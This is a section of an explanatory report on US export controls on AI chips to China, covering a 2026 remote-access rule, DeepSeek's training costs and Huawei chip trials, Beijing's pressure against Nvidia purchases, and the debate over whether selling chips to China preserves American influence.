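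After the June 2025 story, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. It noted that servers with Nvidia chips are not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions". But it also said evading export controls was illegal and promised to cooperate with governments that asked for help, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese firms to follow local laws, and objected to pressure on other countries to limit their cooperation with China.

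### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended Chinese companies' general freedom to rent Nvidia chips abroad on 19 November 2026, when a 132-page rule took effect. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS skipped the usual public comment. Johnson describes the new limits as applying to data centres in countries under US arms embargoes. But the official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), applies to data centres in any foreign country if they serve customers from the embargoed countries, which include China.

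The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

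Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing score of 12,000,000. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips

Derek Aw's 300 servers would exceed that about three times over, the Indonesian racks nearly eight times, and ByteDance's planned cluster almost 120 times. The servers in the hard-drive story would exceed it if they held H100s, but 300 servers with older A100s would fall just below it.

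A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This requirement does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments.

Chinese companies still have several ways to rent chips. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so it could approve some large deals. A customer can also stay under the threshold. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, but a company might rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. Those chips would be of limited use for training one large model, because they would have to exchange data constantly, but they could run models for users.

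The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on shopping sites and social media. This matters to ByteDance because TikTok depends on one. The same chips can often also train language models, and outsiders may have trouble telling which of the two a customer is using them for.

Enforcement depends heavily on what data centres find out about their customers. The rule covers a Malaysian subsidiary with a Chinese parent and calls for data centres to check for indirect ownership. But local directors and an offshore parent, like those of the company in Kuala Lumpur, can make that check difficult.

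The legality of older deals is less settled than the lawyers' comments to the Journal suggested. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

Neither the rule's opening summary nor the BIS press release mentions the Journal's stories. The press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Officials were working on cloud access before the first of the four stories. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in January 2024 to keep "foreign malicious actors" off US cloud services. By the time Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, the department was finalizing a remote-access rule that The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access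 Rule* described as long overdue. The stories may have added to the pressure, but there is no good evidence that they caused the rule.

Chinese companies responded within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November, "It sets everyone back in China", and the company warned that its next generation of models could take longer to develop. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Kok and colleagues reported that bankers had stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would serve ByteDance, and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia. These reactions are early, but they suggest that the computing power would be hard to replace, since companies have little reason to alarm their investors otherwise.

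How much the rule sets China back will depend on what else Washington does. Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, estimates that strict enforcement could give the United States 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of six times. But that scenario also includes a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 licences, so restricting remote access accounts for only part of the difference.

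Emont and colleagues report that cloud companies are already looking beyond Southeast Asia. Moving could exempt them from the licence requirement for the five named countries, but the limit on serving Chinese customers would still apply. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter controls on chip purchases on countries that tolerate evasion.

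## Whether Chinese AI can do without the best American chips

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company owned by the trading firm High-Flyer, released a model called R1. Within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors had noticed DeepSeek's statement that an earlier model, V3, cost only $5.6 million to train on weakened Nvidia chips. If that was enough, the premise that China needs the best chips to do as well looked wrong.

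According to Raffaele Huang's reporting that month, however, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told China's premier, Li Qiang, that US chip restrictions were still a bottleneck. Liang had some reason to overstate the shortage to an official who could help. But unlike most of the investors selling Nvidia shares, he knew what DeepSeek lacked.

### What the $5.6 million bought

DeepSeek's figure comes from a single multiplication. The company reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. It assumed a price of $2 per hour:

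2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

A cluster of 2,000 chips would get through that many hours in about 58 days.

In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to the House Science Committee, Gregory Allen (2025) pointed out that the $5.6 million figure covers only the final, successful training run. It leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments, the cost of running the model for users, and what DeepSeek's owner, High-Flyer, paid for hardware. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the two companies had spent $1.63 billion on servers, about 290 times as much as the training figure. The two numbers measure different things, since the same servers can train many models, but a rival would need far more than $5.6 million to repeat what DeepSeek did.

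Many commentators concluded from DeepSeek that the controls had failed and that developers no longer needed huge numbers of top American chips. Allen saw some merit in the first conclusion but thought the second was wrong.

DeepSeek could have bought its H800s lawfully. The Biden administration did not restrict sales of the A800 and H800 until October 2023, although former officials told Allen that it had realized by December 2022 that those sales would undermine its policy. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year to 31 October 2023, but nobody outside the company knows how much came from these two chips.

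DeepSeek might have lied about its hardware, because admitting that it had H100s would have meant admitting to a breach of US law. Chinese media have claimed that it trained R1 on H100s, and SemiAnalysis estimated that it had at least 10,000 of them in its data centres. But the analyst Ben Thompson noticed that many of DeepSeek's technical improvements are ideal for chips with slow links, which are the H800's main weakness. Engineers with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to make those improvements. Allen concluded that a developer can train a model as good as V3 on H800s alone, whatever other chips DeepSeek owned.

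So V3 is good evidence against the October 2022 rules, which still allowed sales of the H800, a chip with the H100's full calculating speed. It is much weaker evidence against the later rules, which restrict the H800 too.

DeepSeek's success can also be read as a sign that the controls still constrain Chinese AI. Allen judged its January 2025 models to be about as good as the best American ones of the previous summer, which put DeepSeek roughly half a year behind. DeepSeek also published its efficient methods, some of which American companies already knew, and a competitor with ten times the hardware can benefit from them too. The Wire China's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) accordingly argued that computing power "remains key to long-term strategic advantage".

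Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* took the opposite view, that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. The two views are partly compatible, because a shortage can push engineers to write better software and still leave them worse off than they would be with more chips.

### DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips

DeepSeek's next model was a more direct test. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips, but it failed to train the model on them and had to delay the release. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek delays next AI model amid Huawei chip challenges* describes repeated technical problems, after which DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips.

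The Journal later reported much the same, citing insiders. According to The Decoder's summary, DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, found the results inadequate and switched to Nvidia chips, allegedly smuggled, for some of the training. The work began to progress only after the switch.

This is some of the best evidence for the third premise, because DeepSeek had excellent engineers, official encouragement and strong commercial reasons to make domestic chips work. But it is one company's experience with the Huawei chips of 2025, and Huawei has since released better ones.

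Other Chinese researchers were gloomy too. At a conference in Beijing, Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 per cent at best, according to The Decoder. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, had said in 2025 that the country was "not behind" in AI, but Lin was better placed to know what Chinese developers lacked.

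### What cheap models show about computing power

By May 2024 China had more than 200 large language models, according to state media figures in Fortune (2024). But Raffaele Huang (2024) had already reported in January, in *Nvidia's New China Pickle*, that many smaller companies were giving up on building their own models and turning to applications. One founder, who was developing a nursing-care app, planned to skip Nvidia's latest chips for China and lease computing power from Baidu or Huawei instead.

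The bigger companies then started a price war. On 15 May 2024 ByteDance priced its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Alibaba soon cut the price of one of its models by about 97 per cent, from 20 yuan to 0.5. Baidu made two of its models free four hours later, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

The price cuts don't show that these companies had computing power to spare, because a company can charge less than it spends. Baidu still had costs to cover when it dropped its prices to zero in four hours. Alibaba, ByteDance and the others were using low-priced models to win customers for their cloud businesses, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese tech giants bet big on AI to boost cloud business* (2024). Chinese internet companies have fought similar price wars over food delivery and ride-hailing, as The Star's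 *Alibaba sparks China AI price war with spate of steep discounts* (2024) notes.

Some price cuts reflect efficiency. KrASIA attributes the 2023 cuts to better training methods and economies of scale, and reports that Baidu reduced the cost of running its main model by 99 per cent. The 2024 discounts suggest at most that the large companies had enough chips to serve the customers they hoped to attract. They don't show whether anyone had enough to train a leading model.

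### Three reasons to turn down a permitted chip

The Journal's January 2024 story and later reporting by others describe three reasons for Chinese companies to decline the chips that Nvidia may lawfully sell them. Only one has much to do with quality, so such refusals don't necessarily mean that Chinese chips are now good enough.

Nvidia's new chips for China were weaker than its earlier products. Alibaba and Tencent told Nvidia in early 2024 that they would order far fewer chips than they had planned before the U.S. tightened its export rules. Companies testing the H20, the best of the new chips, said they needed more of them to match the computing power of the earlier products, which raised their costs. Developers considered the best Chinese chips as capable as American ones for running models and for simpler training, but the H20's fast links still gave it an advantage in large clusters.

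A later case shows why low demand for a weakened chip isn't necessarily good news for Huawei. In September 2025 big Chinese companies showed little interest in the RTX6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, which was losing to the RTX5090, an Nvidia chip that the United States bans from China. Samples of the RTX6000D performed worse than the RTX5090, which buyers could easily find on the grey market for less than half the price, according to CP24's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025).

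The second reason is fear that Washington will change the rules again. Adapting software and data centres to a new chip is expensive, and the money is wasted if the company can't reorder the chip. In late 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to get round a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Nvidia Finds Reduced China Demand For Slower Chips*. A senior executive at Alibaba Cloud told the Journal that with restrictions likely to tighten, "you'd better start thinking about alternatives now". The halt to H20 sales in April 2025 showed that buyers had been right to be cautious.

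The third is pressure from Beijing. The Journal's 2024 story described an early form of it, in which state-owned telecom operators and other official buyers called for domestic chips in their tenders. One bought about $390 million of servers with Huawei chips in October 2023. Private companies had more freedom then, and their engineers told the Journal that Nvidia would remain the priority for the next year.

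### Beijing's campaign against Nvidia's chips

Beijing began to discourage private purchases more openly after Washington allowed H20 sales to China again. In July 2025 Chinese companies rushed to place orders, and most people in the industry still considered the H20 the best chip they could get for running models, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. But the Chinese government was wary of depending on chips that Washington controlled. It asked Nvidia for assurances that the chips posed no security risk, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*.

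A day after the report on the RTX6000D's poor reception, Nvidia's shares fell on news that China had banned purchases of its chips, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Beijing now believed domestic processors were at least as good as the weakened ones Nvidia could sell. Since companies were already unenthusiastic about the RTX6000D, the ban probably did them little harm.

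The H200 was a harder choice for Beijing because it is far more powerful than the H20. In January 2026 officials reportedly asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). Later the government let ByteDance and Tencent each import about 10,000 of the chips to help them catch up with American rivals, according to a Financial Times story listed in Techmeme's *Beijing allowed ByteDance and Tencent to each receive about 10,000 Nvidia H200*. The government held back the much larger stock in Hong Kong.

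Most of this news came from outlets other than the Journal, and nearly all of it rests on unnamed sources. Still, it is fairly clear that Beijing was strictest about chips that Chinese makers could more or less match, and made small exceptions for a chip they could not. If Beijing had thought Huawei's products were good enough for China's leading developers, it would not have needed to let in any H200s.

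### Huawei's Ascend chips

The Journal was already following Huawei's attempt to replace Nvidia before the campaign began. Raffaele Huang reported that major Chinese internet companies ordered at least 5,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2023, for delivery through 2024 because Huawei could not make them any faster. That is a modest order for an industry, since one large training cluster could use 5,000 chips.

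In August 2024 the Journal reported that Huawei was telling customers its next chip, the Ascend 910C, was comparable to Nvidia's H100. ByteDance, Baidu and the state-owned operator China Mobile were in early talks to buy it, according to NBC Los Angeles. Huawei was also having production delays with its existing chips and might lose access to parts and the latest memory, according to TrendForce's (2024) summary of the story. The following spring the Journal reported that Huawei was about to test the 910D, which it hoped could replace Nvidia's high-end chips. Huawei expected the first samples by late May 2025, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Developing New Chip for China After H20 Restrictions* (2025).

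Despite early interest in the 910C and the government's encouragement, Huawei struggled to persuade big private technology companies to adopt it in quantity, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026). A chip that matched the H100 in use should have sold easily, because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the H100. Huawei did better with the 910C's successor, the 950PR. ByteDance and Alibaba tested it, liked the results and planned to place orders in March 2026.

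By late 2026 Huawei's chips still trailed Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei plans to double computing power with each generation and to start selling the Ascend 960 in 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has split the 960 into two chips and moved the training version up by nine months. Huawei also tries to compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and it says its system will soon link as many as 100,000. That could narrow the gap for customers who can get that many chips.

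Few Chinese AI companies can do without the best American chips. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, was running at 98 per cent of capacity in November 2026, and buyers including DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year, an analyst told Kok and colleagues. Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight supplies of components. US controls have cut Huawei off from the latest memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It now designs its own memory, but has revealed little about how much it can produce.

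Allen had warned in 2025 that output might grow quickly. SMIC expected to be able to process 50,000 wafers a month at its most advanced level by the end of that year. That would be enough for millions of 910Cs a year if SMIC made nothing else, but it also makes other products, including chips for Huawei's phones. The waiting lists suggest that production has not kept up with demand, even if it has grown a good deal.

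Software is another obstacle. Developers have spent years writing programs for Nvidia's software platform, CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature. Allen told Congress that a lack of compatible software was leaving many Ascend chips underused, and that moving all of a company's work from one platform to the other would probably take several years.

These limits matter more for training, where thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, than for running finished models. Leading Chinese developers have split their work accordingly. They still train largely on Nvidia chips but increasingly run the finished models on domestic ones, The Straits Times reports. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. The third premise therefore still holds fairly well for training, but much less well for running models.

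Huawei's position looks stronger in sales figures. Eric Xu, one of its leaders, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That is plausible, as Deng (2026) had reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two Chinese companies were set to dominate. But the American and Chinese governments have both restricted Nvidia's sales, so Huawei's lead is weak evidence of which chip customers would choose if sales were unrestricted. Hutong Research estimated that Nvidia still had 55 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025.

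### Jensen Huang's argument for selling to China

In August 2025 Raffaele Huang, Lingling Wei and Amrith Ramkumar wrote about Jensen Huang's lobbying on chip sales. Jensen Huang argued that restrictions speed up Chinese self-reliance, and that selling chips to China therefore preserves American influence. He had been making a version of this argument since at least May 2023, when, according to Fortune, he warned that the controls would encourage China to build rivals to Nvidia's products.

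In this argument, a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead. Huawei earns money to improve its chips, and the customer's engineers improve Huawei's software by using it. In time Huawei can compete outside China as well. Nvidia has a lot to lose if that happens. Jensen Huang said in July 2025 that more than 1.5 million developers in China were building on Nvidia's platform, and he told investors that China could be a $50 billion market that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products there.

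There is decent evidence for the first steps. Alibaba and Tencent moved some orders to Huawei after Nvidia downgraded its chips. When Washington stopped H20 sales in 2025, Chinese chipmakers hurried to fill the gap, as Geopolitechs describes. Huawei is now exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

It is much less clear that selling more chips would have prevented this. In July 2021, more than a year before the first broad limits on AI chips, SMIC began making chips at the 7-nanometre level it uses for Ascend. CSET's *Huawei Readies New Chip to Challenge Nvidia, Surmounting U.S. Sanctions* (2024) notes that Washington had restricted exports to Huawei since 2019, so a defender of Jensen Huang's view could reply that Beijing was already responding to American pressure. If so, resuming GPU sales would not remove the original motive.

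Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 is a bigger problem for the argument. Sales can preserve influence only if China allows them. US officials had publicly said they were licensing the H20 partly to keep Chinese companies hooked on American chips. Their remarks spread on Chinese social media, where some users called for the country to reject Nvidia altogether. Telling customers that a sale is meant to keep them dependent gives them a reason to refuse it.

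Those who favour the controls also dispute that selling American chips to China takes business from Huawei. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to Tencent adds to China's supply without reducing Huawei's sales. Huawei's output is limited by shortages of manufacturing equipment and memory, which the United States restricts separately, and more customers would not relieve either shortage soon. Allen's earlier CSIS report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, lists preventing a viable alternative from Huawei and SMIC as one of two conditions for the controls to succeed. But Allen thought that controls could "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

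Jensen Huang's case is stronger over a longer period. Huawei can invest the proceeds of a 60 per cent price rise in future production, and DeepSeek will have a strong incentive to make its models run well on 160,000 Ascend chips. Other companies can then use much of the software developed for that purpose. How much this should worry Washington depends on whether a few years' lead in AI is worth more than Nvidia's long-term position in China, and on whether Beijing would let Nvidia keep that position.
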